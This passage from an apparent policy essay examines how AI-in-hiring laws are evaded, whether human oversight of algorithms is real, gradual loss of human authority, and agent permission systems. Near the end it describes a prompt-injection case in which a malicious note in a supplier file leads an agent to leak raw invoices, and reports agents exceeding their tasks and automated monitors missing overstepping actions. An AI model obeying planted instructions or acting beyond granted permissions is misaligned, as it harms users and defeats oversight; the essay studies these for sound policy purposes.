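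A firm that really employs 49 people has done nothing wrong, because the legislature chose to exempt it. A firm that lies about its headcount has broken the rule but hasn't challenged the idea that workers in larger firms should have a council. Neither is much evidence that the norm has weakened. Because the threshold is a number, attempts to escape the rule are concentrated among firms near it, where a drafter can at least see them. New York's three-part trigger contains a similar but hidden threshold, the point at which the score outweighs every other criterion. Nobody can plot how employers cluster around that point, because they don't file the weights they use.

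### Principles backed by rules

The criminologist John Braithwaite argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that exact rules make the law more certain when the conduct they govern is simple, stable and not very lucrative, such as driving speeds, but less certain when it is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. Well-advised firms arrange their affairs to avoid each rule, legislators add another to close the gap, and the added rules create more gaps. He proposes a binding principle, backed by rules that serve as examples and give way when they conflict with it.

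Part of his evidence comes from nursing homes. Australian inspectors, who judged homes against 31 broad standards, agreed with one another more closely than American inspectors, who had hundreds of specific ones. The American inspectors could not check hundreds of items in one visit, so they concentrated on different ones. But the Australian inspectors also walked round each home and talked to the staff and residents, which few regulators will do for a hiring department.

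For the employer with five recruiters, the principle might be that no applicant is rejected unless a person has judged their application. The examples would then state that neither confirming rejections in batches nor giving the software's score 49 percent of the weight and using the same score for the other 51 percent counts as judging. The principle would still cover practices the examples omit, such as spending two minutes on each of the 8,500 applications. Drafters would have to state that the examples don't limit the principle, because courts sometimes read a general phrase as covering only things like the ones listed beside it.

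The drawback is that people no longer have clear notice of what the rule requires. An employer that reviews each file for six minutes can't be sure whether that is enough, and neither can a rejected applicant's lawyer.

Braithwaite's advice also seems to conflict with Kaplow's, since Kaplow's arithmetic favoured an exact rule for hiring. In the invented figures used earlier, the rule saved $500,000 a year for one large employer, so a single $2 million redraft to close a loophole would wipe out the saving. For a hundred such employers, the rule would save about $238 million a year, enough to pay for 119 redrafts. If we count only the costs of administering the law, Kaplow's result therefore still holds for a common kind of decision, despite evasion. But a legislature can't redraft a statute 119 times a year, and the calculation leaves out the loss to applicants, who have no protection until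 the loophole is closed.

### Looking through the arrangement

Tax authorities have long fought creative compliance. Since 2013, British law has let the country's tax authority cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". In 2010, the US Congress wrote a similar court doctrine into statute. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

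A hiring statute could likewise disregard any human involvement whose main purpose is to remove a decision from the law's coverage. Such a clause would easily cover an employer that used to let its software reject people automatically and added a recruiter to click "confirm" the week the statute took effect.

The clause would work badly in two other cases. First, the employer with five recruiters may have had them all along and may sincerely believe that they decide. The clause would miss this more common problem because the employer has no purpose of avoidance. Second, the employer might hire seven more recruiters purely to escape the statute, and they might read half the applications properly. The clause would catch the employer because its motive is avoidance, even though it has done what the norm requires. So has the New York employer that stopped using the tools, at least if people now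 read those applications.

A better clause would test substance instead of motive, based on whether the human's involvement changes anything apart from its legal effect. This is close to the first half of the American tax test. The clause would apply to the sincere employer but not to the one with twelve recruiters. However, someone would have to establish what would have happened without the human, which is much harder than tracing money through a set of accounts. Sandroni and Katz's theorem also applies here, so the clause could have only limited success against evasion.

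### Adding to the list later

A legislature can let a regulator add to a law's list of covered uses without new legislation. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over the uses in Annex III, if the new use falls within one of the existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. If a Colorado regulator had the same power, it could add software that decides who sees a job advertisement, which the state's legislature excluded.

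Extending the list helps if it names too few kinds of decision, but not if an employer admits that hiring is on the list and insists that its recruiters do the hiring. It is also slow. If drafting and consultation take 18 months, one employer will have dealt with 180,000 applications in the meantime. Britain had this problem with synthetic drugs, because chemists altered a molecule as soon as ministers banned it. In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of psychoactive substances in general, with exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and others, in effect moving from a list towards a principle.

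Extendable lists also have political drawbacks. Businesses can't plan around a list that may grow, and unelected officials decide what it covers. Lobbyists who lose in the legislature can try again with the regulator, which can often remove entries as well as add them.

### Making the user prove it, and say so

A presumption of coverage would address New York's problem more directly. The law would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants unless the employer proved that people made the decisions. Colorado's rules contain such a presumption. The five recruiters could probably rebut it only for the 1,500 applications they read with care, which are roughly the ones the law should exempt.

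This would add to the employer's record-keeping. If writing down a reason takes one minute, documenting the 1,500 would take 25 hours a month. Documenting all 10,000 would take 167 hours, which is more than one recruiter's whole working month and time not spent reading applications. A small employer that reads every application but records nothing could have a weaker case than a large one that keeps good records but reviews applications poorly.

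*Null Compliance* proposes going further, so that the law would cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claimed to use it. Two employers with the same software would then have the same duties, and applicants would know whether the law applied. But an employer could no longer reduce its duties by relying less on the score. The researchers concede that the present trigger may give employers a reason to rely less on their tools. Losing that incentive to put a human in charge may matter little in a law about biased software, but it is a serious loss in a law meant to keep humans in authority.

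A presumption also works only if someone knows that the tool exists, so an employer that has never published anything about its tool will not have to rebut it. Legislators can require employers who claim an exemption to register the claim, with the name of the tool and the reason the law doesn't apply. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act put such a duty on suppliers who relied on Article 6(3).

If employers had been required to list audits in one public register and exemptions in another, the Cornell students could have concluded that any employer in neither register either had no scoring tool or was breaking the law. Vendors' customer lists could often have shown which. The 23 employers who told Consumer Reports that the law did not apply would have had to give the city their reasons in a statement signed by a manager, and a false statement would itself have been an offence.

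Filing a form takes an employer little effort, but somebody has to read it. Colorado's legislature assumed two-fifths of a post for its act, which would give an official about 700 hours a year, or one hour for each of 700 claims. Claims that nobody examines may do harm, because an employer can point to its entry in the register as though the city had approved it. Claims may also be wrong. French firms already declare their head count to the tax authorities, and many apparently declare it wrongly. Random inspections would deter some of that if the inspectors were better at finding problems than those in New York, who found a single problem in 32 audits.

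## Can anyone check that human control is real?

Process standards assume that a person supervising a machine can catch its mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared that assumption with research on how people use algorithms and found little support for it. Green collected 41 documents on how governments should use algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten texts about risk scores in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from a machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

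An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign them. Human discretion helps only if officials use it well, and Green found that they mostly don't. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. "Meaningful" human involvement usually includes understanding the algorithm, but in some experiments, explanations of its output made people trust its wrong answers more.

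Some of this evidence came from a 2019 experiment in which Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate the score was. Seeing it also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The workers were not judges, but Green's later review found similar problems among officials.

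Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making a poor tool look safe and shifting the blame to its operators. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, and to include evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The agency could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

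This would put the burden of proof on the agency, so a citizen would no longer have to show afterwards that a review was a sham. But private employers have no equivalent of democratic approval, and the agency would still need a way to measure whether oversight by its staff works.

### What reviewers catch

Most of Green's evidence predates the chatbots that now draft letters and summarise applications, but newer experiments have tested reviewers on more current tasks, including hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes per round to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Over 1,526 rounds, the researchers varied which racial group a simulated AI favoured. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that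 group up to 90 percent of the time, and previous hiring experience made no difference.

Participants had no real vacancy to fill, so they may have cared less than recruiters do. But the result is a problem for anyone who checks decisions one file at a time. The researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so a participant could have defended almost any single choice, and the AI's influence was visible only in the pattern across many choices.

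Reviewers can miss an error even when the correct answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The teachers were also told which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 or, in another version, 2. When the fair mark was 8 and teachers were told a colleague had given the 5, their own marks were off by 1.4 points on average. When they were told an AI had given it, the gap was 0.3 points (22 percent) larger in the regression, but only 0.2 points larger in the raw averages. When the fair mark was 2, the stated source of the 5 made no significant difference.

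This asymmetry would also hurt job applicants, who lose interviews because of unfairly low scores. But the label explains only a small part of the problem. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, nearly half of the three-point error remained after their review.

Doctors missed even more in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). They sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe (epocrates). The exact rates are uncertain because only 20 doctors took part, but 19 of them sent at least one reply containing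 an error (Medical Economics, *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*).

Trained reviewers can still be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received advice without them. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who had been told that the AI could err later reported noticing errors, compared with 82 percent of the others, though people who notice some errors may still miss many.

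An older experiment with 27 radiologists found larger effects. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy on mammograms fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to clinics, because the AI was simulated. It also made ten correct suggestions that established its credibility, then was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images.

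Other studies are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an assistant that cited its sources raised reviewers' accuracy on debt cases by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time they spent checking most of the legal requirements. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5 percent of an AI's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and they usually identified these. Because this figure comes from their own reports, it may leave out fabrications they missed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's, especially when they deliberated more.

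People can improve on a machine's decisions, at least when they have time and can check its sources. But we can't conclude that this is happening at a particular firm just because a reviewer is present or feels confident.

### Time per case

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. If interviews and meetings take 40 of each recruiter's 160 hours a month, the five recruiters have a combined 600 hours for review, or 3.6 minutes for each of the 10,000 applications.

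An inspector could use the software's timestamps to calculate how long reviewers spend on each decision. Very short times are good evidence against real review, because nobody can judge a CV in four seconds. Longer times are much weaker evidence that the review was real. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables in company reports. The average time was 55 seconds for both right and wrong answers. After adjusting for participants' other characteristics, the researchers found that slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

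Review time is also as easy to fake in hiring as in military targeting. An army can show officers every target for exactly ten seconds, and a recruiter can leave a file open while answering email.

### How often the human overrules the machine

Some regulators look at disagreement instead. Green notes that European data protection authorities and the ICO warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if the human nearly always agrees with the machine. Judging review by how often the human disagrees can reward bad review.

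The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose the AI gets 200 of the 10,000 applications wrong. The recruiters catch 30 percent of those errors, about the same rate as the doctors, but also wrongly reverse 5 percent of the AI's 9,800 correct decisions. They fix 60 errors, leave 140 and add 490 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 630.

| | AI errors fixed | Correct decisions reversed | Rate of overruling | Errors remaining |
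|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters confirm everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| Recruiters in the example | 60 | 490 | 5.5% | 630 |
| A more careful team | 120 | 30 | 1.5% | 110 |

The recruiters in the example overrule the AI 550 times and are right in only 11 percent of those cases. The more careful team overrules it about a quarter as often and leaves far fewer errors. Even a perfect team would overrule it only 200 times, so a regulator who required an override rate of at least 5 percent would force any team to make at least 300 wrong overrides a month.

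With the same catch and reversal rates, review would reduce the total only if the AI were wrong in more than one case in seven. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies that fits this result. The survey found that combining people and AI made performance worse where the AI outperformed people and improved it where the AI didn't. As the AI improves, reviewers therefore have to become much more selective to be of any use.

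Forecasts of what review can achieve also depend on how many errors people fix. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, normally assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that an AI flags for them. If they correct only 60 percent, 17 jurisdictions reach the target by reviewing the flagged cases, compared with 21 if they correct all of them. The recruiters have a harder job because they have no indication of which scores are wrong.

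The total in the hiring example treats all errors as equally bad, but they may not be. Suppose all 490 wrong reversals gave interviews to weak candidates, and all 60 correct ones gave interviews to strong candidates who would have been rejected. The review would still be worthwhile if rejecting a strong candidate were more than about eight times as bad as interviewing a weak one.

Employers can raise the rate of overruling by having recruiters swap the applicants ranked 4,000th and 4,001st, which changes nothing for either applicant, or lower it by making disagreement laborious. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer of the AI's figures if they had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. Requiring a written reason only for overruling the software would probably have the same effect, so reviewers should have to give a reason for agreeing too.

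### Planted errors

A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. At the hiring firm, an inspector could plant fictitious candidates whose scores are too low, like those in the proposed experiment with two wordings. Reviewing 40 of them a month at 3.6 minutes each would take the recruiters 2.4 hours. If they caught 12, their true catch rate would probably lie between 18 and 45 percent. An estimate this precise could expose rubber-stamping but couldn't rank two fairly good firms.

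The result depends heavily on which errors the inspector plants. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules to recognise. An employer that chose its own test for hiring decisions would have an incentive to plant errors that are easy to spot.

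Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Planting 200 errors among 10,000 applications would double the error rate, which might make recruiters more alert than usual. A recruiter who overruled every low score would also catch every planted error, so the inspector has to plant correctly scored applications too and count how many of those the recruiters reverse.

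### A second reader who has not seen the score

An inspector can also have another recruiter judge the same application without seeing the AI's score. If both recruiters saw the score, they may agree only because it influenced them both. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers who have seen the same suggestion can overstate the quality of their work. At 20 minutes each, 100 independent readings a month would take 33 hours, or more than a quarter of one recruiter's review time.

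Even then, high agreement may mean little. If an employer rejects 95 percent of applicants, two people who each reject 95 percent at random would agree about 90 percent of the time. An employer could exploit this by submitting a sample full of hopeless applications, so the inspector should choose borderline ones.

Competent recruiters also disagree with one another, so the inspector needs a baseline for how often they agree. Suppose two independent readers agree on 75 percent of borderline applications. If a recruiter who sees the AI's scores agrees with those readers on 55 percent and with the AI on 98 percent, the AI is probably making the decisions. The comparison would fail if the independent readers had used the same software for years and come to rate applications the way it does.

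### Records of what the reviewer opened

Software can log which documents a reviewer opened, and when. *Counting the Bandages* used such logs in an experiment with language models as the reviewers. When the researchers told the models that 3 percent of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30 percent, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. When the researchers gave the true rate, the models looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The models' behaviour is weak evidence about recruiters, but the experiment shows that a log can reveal skipped checks that a signature would not.

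A log of opened files can show that a human reviewer skipped a case more reliably than it can show that they reviewed one. It is more informative to record whether the reviewer made a judgement before or after seeing the algorithm's score. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better if they first made their own preliminary decision. An employer could hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a judgement, and the log would then show how often seeing the score changed it. A recruiter could defeat this by entering "reject" for everyone, but would then miss the planted strong candidates unless the score prompted a change of mind. Combining several measures is worthwhile because cheating on all of them takes more effort than cheating on one.

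### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a military system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Officers then approved strikes on people the system had marked. One officer told Abraham he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

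The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers who gave this account were anonymous, and the military had an obvious interest in denying it.

The dispute is therefore about how well officers reviewed the targets, and their formal approval can't settle that. Timestamps, logs of which files officers opened and counts of how many targets they rejected could help, but outsiders don't have them. At 20 seconds each, approving all 37,000 people as targets would have taken one officer about 206 hours.

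The officers also said that the army had checked several hundred of the system's targets by hand and found about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking that a target was male would have spared hardly any of the men among them. The army's test measured the machine's accuracy. To test whether the officers could catch its errors, the army would have had to include known errors among the names it gave them.

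### Testing for compliance

The EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how to test that oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have had training and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm could pass even if its overseers miss every faulty output. In the second, the auditor observes the overseers at work and measures whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. This requires expertise in running experiments, and the firm might have to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

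Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, perhaps by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money but might miss the worst firms, because an employer with good paperwork and careless recruiters would get a clear result and avoid testing. Regulators could instead randomly select some firms for testing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It provides a template for documenting who monitors a system and how they can intervene. It also distinguishes correcting single outputs from monitoring results over days or weeks. Such monitoring could have revealed the racial bias in the résumé experiment.

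Harm is the right thing to measure, but it is hard to observe in hiring. The employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it can't count its wrong rejections. It could interview 100 randomly chosen low-scoring applicants to see how many were worth hiring, though the result would depend on the interviewers' judgment. If the interviewers found none worth hiring, the employer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it was wrong about fewer than 3 percent of low scorers. With 8,500 low scorers a month, that could still mean up to 255 wrong rejections each month.

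Bauer proposes financial guarantees of human backup instead of measurement, arguing that the ability to override a system doesn't show in its output and decays when the system works well. A provider could promise to pay the client if the service fails, which would be expensive if its reviewers did nothing. If the client could prove only half of the failures, the payment would have to be twice the loss. Courts may refuse to enforce payments so far above the loss, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce them. Even if a court did, a rejected applicant would receive nothing, because they are not a party to the contract.

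None of these proposals can measure oversight where people disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, so an auditor can't simply count the unfair decisions that a reviewer missed. The AI Act requires overseers to be aware of their own tendency to over-rely on a machine, but Langer and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet test for this awareness. Without concrete standards, a firm can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

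Testing also requires many cases, and the most serious decisions are rare. An officer would have to pass about 60 tests without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that their failure rate is below one in 20. A president might one day have only minutes to judge a missile warning. They could practice in 60 drills, but would probably know that each one was a drill.

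## Can authority be lost in decisions nobody calls consequential?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over economies, cultures and states as machines gradually replace them in ordinary ways, even if no single replacement crosses a line. This challenges a view shared by advocates of bright lines, domain lists, process standards and open terms. They would each have an inspector test human control over different decisions, but they all assume that people who keep control of the important decisions will keep their authority.

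### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions partly through explicit acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, while governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers, who can refuse orders. The researchers suspect that this second kind of influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

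Suppose the director of a firm tells five recruiters to quietly reject everyone over fifty. One of them might refuse, and another might call a regulator. If software does the screening, the director only has to change a weight in the scoring formula. The director still makes every decision they made before, and has more control over the result. But the firm has lost a human check, which no statute protected because the recruiters' ability to object was never a decision.

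Competition drives the process, since firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The remedies can also backfire. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays people an income, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

All this is a forecast, and when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of US national income had stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer now than it did in January 2025, but progress in AI doesn't by itself show that institutions will stop responding to people.

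Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that require human oversight of "critical decisions", along with limits on AI autonomy in particular fields and on AI ownership of assets. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit means giving up something valuable, and the more is given up, the harder firms and governments will try to get around the limit. On this view, a statute like Colorado's would delay the loss of human authority, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for what to do with the extra time.

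### Three routes past a careful employer

Even if the employer with 10,000 applications a month hired all 21 recruiters it needs and they read every application properly, it could still lose authority over whom it hires.

People can begin to lose authority over a decision before they make it. A manager asks a chatbot to draft the criteria for a vacancy, and the draft requires five years of continuous experience. The recruiters then apply that criterion on their own and turn away every applicant who took time off to care for a parent. Colorado's act would probably not cover the draft, which isn't about any particular applicant. It would cover a shortlist, but software that produces one can do most of the narrowing before a human chooses. If software cuts 1,000 applicants to ten and a recruiter picks one, the software has narrowed the field a hundredfold and the recruiter tenfold.

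People can also lose authority gradually, as small decisions add up. The employer buys a tool that writes advertisements, then one that drafts interview questions, then others that summarise references and suggest salaries. Each purchase is sensible, and no single tool would be responsible for the overall loss. But if each tool reduced people's remaining influence by 5 percent, they would have less than half of their original influence after the fourteenth.

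Suppose an AI purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for anything above $1,000. If it makes 1,000 purchases of $900 each, it spends $900,000 without asking anyone. This can happen even if nobody splits orders to stay below the threshold, as firms sometimes do, because many things cost $900. Together, the purchases may also tie the employer to one supplier without a manager ever having considered that choice.

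The last route is advice that people nearly always follow. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A head of recruitment might likewise ask one which departments should grow.

This is the least clear-cut of the three. A patient who always follows a good doctor's advice has not lost authority over their own body, because they could refuse the advice or see another doctor. The head of recruitment loses authority only when they can no longer judge the advice or manage without it. That could take ten years of sound advice, and they would have the same right to refuse throughout.

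### What an agent has to ask about

AI agents, which can use tools to act as well as answer, make this an everyday problem because they take so many small actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

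Regulators have done little to define which of those actions matter. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks and found that they tend to confuse a model's capability with the permissions and software around it, which determine what an agent can actually do. In practice, then, developers decide which actions matter when they choose what an agent must ask its user about.

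OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promises that the agent will ask before "actions of consequence", an open-ended term. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) narrows this to actions that "affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. By mid-2026, OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, contained a list with three levels.

| What the user does | Examples |
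|---|---|
| Takes over from the agent | The last step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning |
| Confirms just before the action | Deleting data, changing who has access, sending a message, paying, taking medical-care actions |
| Approves in the original request | Logging in to a site, uploading or moving files, sending sensitive data for a use the user specified |

The list classifies each action separately and sets no limit on their total. It requires confirmation of every payment, so the purchasing agent would stop for confirmation 1,000 times instead of never. The guide lets developers group several imminent, well-defined risky actions into one confirmation. In a version from November 2026, OpenAI leaves permissions to each developer's application and advises asking for approval before making changes.

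Asking the user to approve each action can fail even when the user pays attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the report would break their instruction.

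An experiment tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the forbidden requests. They approved 32.5 percent when shown a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2 percent when shown a statement of the combined effect, drawn from the same facts. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. When the violation ran through several intermediate steps, participants did no better with the statement than with the log, approving 7 of 30 requests with each.

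### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have bypassed them or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one click on "Always allow" lets the agent use an app without asking again, as OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains.

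Most approval prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that users are inattentive. But their attention does seem to decline as prompts accumulate. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that asks less often. Still, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is consistent with this result. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had approved everything in advance.

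Both companies have responded by having a second AI system approve actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a restricted environment, where actions need no approval. The reviewing system allowed 713 of the remaining 720, and the agent stopped to ask a human three times. In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans.

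A machine now applies the definition of a consequential action, and it makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checking system let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Other figures show users exercising more authority. The users who approve 97 percent of individual actions reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step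 to watching and stepping in, or in Baum and Laux's terms, from a gate to a switch. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

### Limits on totals, agendas and whole systems

A cumulative limit is the simplest response to the purchasing problem. If a manager had to review the agent's spending each time the running total was about to pass $10,000, with the count restarting after each review, the 1,000 purchases would lead to 90 reviews. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment who saw the combined effect typically took 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, approving every purchase separately would take about nine hours. In that time, the manager could spend six minutes on each of the 90 batches, and would see that one supplier was getting most of the money.

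The limit has to apply to the employer's whole budget, or ten agents could each spend up to it. It also needs a unit that can be counted. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but it counts only actions the system has refused, so a thousand permitted actions would not trigger it. Influence over hiring has no natural unit, although an employer could cap how many of the steps between advertisement and offer no person has designed.

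Another reply is to reserve agenda-setting for humans, so that people write the criteria and choose the questions even if software does much of the rest. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that people are more willing to exercise judgement at this level. But in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own rules for an agent were less protected than those in a human-in-the-loop comparison group. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task under those rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. An employer that reserved only the criteria for humans would also fail the ICO's test, which requires a person to take part in the individual candidate's case.

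Periodic review covers the whole system instead of single decisions. Once a year, the employer could trace a sample of vacancies from the first idea to the signed contract, note who settled each step, and run one department without the software for a month to see whether its staff can still do the work. This would reveal the combined effect of the fourteen tools, which nobody had noticed, but only after as many as 120,000 applications. Kulveit and colleagues add that human review of complex AI systems may itself depend on more AI. They also expect losses of human influence across the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another, which an employer can't see by reviewing only itself.

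### The cost of covering everything

Extending the norm to every delegation, however small, would probably destroy it, even though this argument might seem to support doing so. Schelling's armies could keep to "no gas" because everyone could recognise a breach, whereas even using a spell-checker slightly breaches a general duty to preserve human influence. Such a duty also fails Jurkovich's test for a norm, because when influence is lost through many sensible purchases, nobody in particular has violated anything.

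Attention is limited too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because a tired reviewer will approve the dangerous one. Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Delegation can also be an exercise of authority. A manager who lets an agent buy the stationery, and can stop it tomorrow, still has authority over those purchases.

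The objection is strong against a wider norm but weaker against cumulative limits and periodic review, since neither requires anyone to treat small decisions as important. A legislature could keep a short list of consequential decisions and separately require large employers to report how much their systems spend or settle without a human, but it would need to know what to measure.

### Measuring influence

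Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The spending measure would capture the $900,000, but the measure of major decisions brings back the original difficulty, because somebody has to say which decisions are major.

Anthropic's study of coding sessions comes closer to a working measure. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. But this count gives trivial and decisive choices the same weight. In Anthropic's broader data on agents, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, but the researchers had to examine each action in isolation. The $900 purchases would also seem fine if examined one at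 a time.

A better test would measure whether outcomes change when people want something different. Suppose an employer tells a random half of its 40 branches to stop counting career gaps against applicants. Researchers would measure how much the share of returning carers who get interviews rises in those branches compared with the others. They would repeat the test each year with a different instruction of similar difficulty, while the branches automated more routine steps and recruiters kept studying every application. If the response shrank over five years, people would have lost authority through decisions that nobody had thought to protect. If the branches still responded as fully as at the start, keeping the important decisions under human control would have been enough, at least inside that firm.

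The researchers would have to run the test for more than one group. Software that follows every order might make the branches more responsive to the director than ever, while recruiters lose the power to refuse a bad order and applicants no longer have anyone to argue with.

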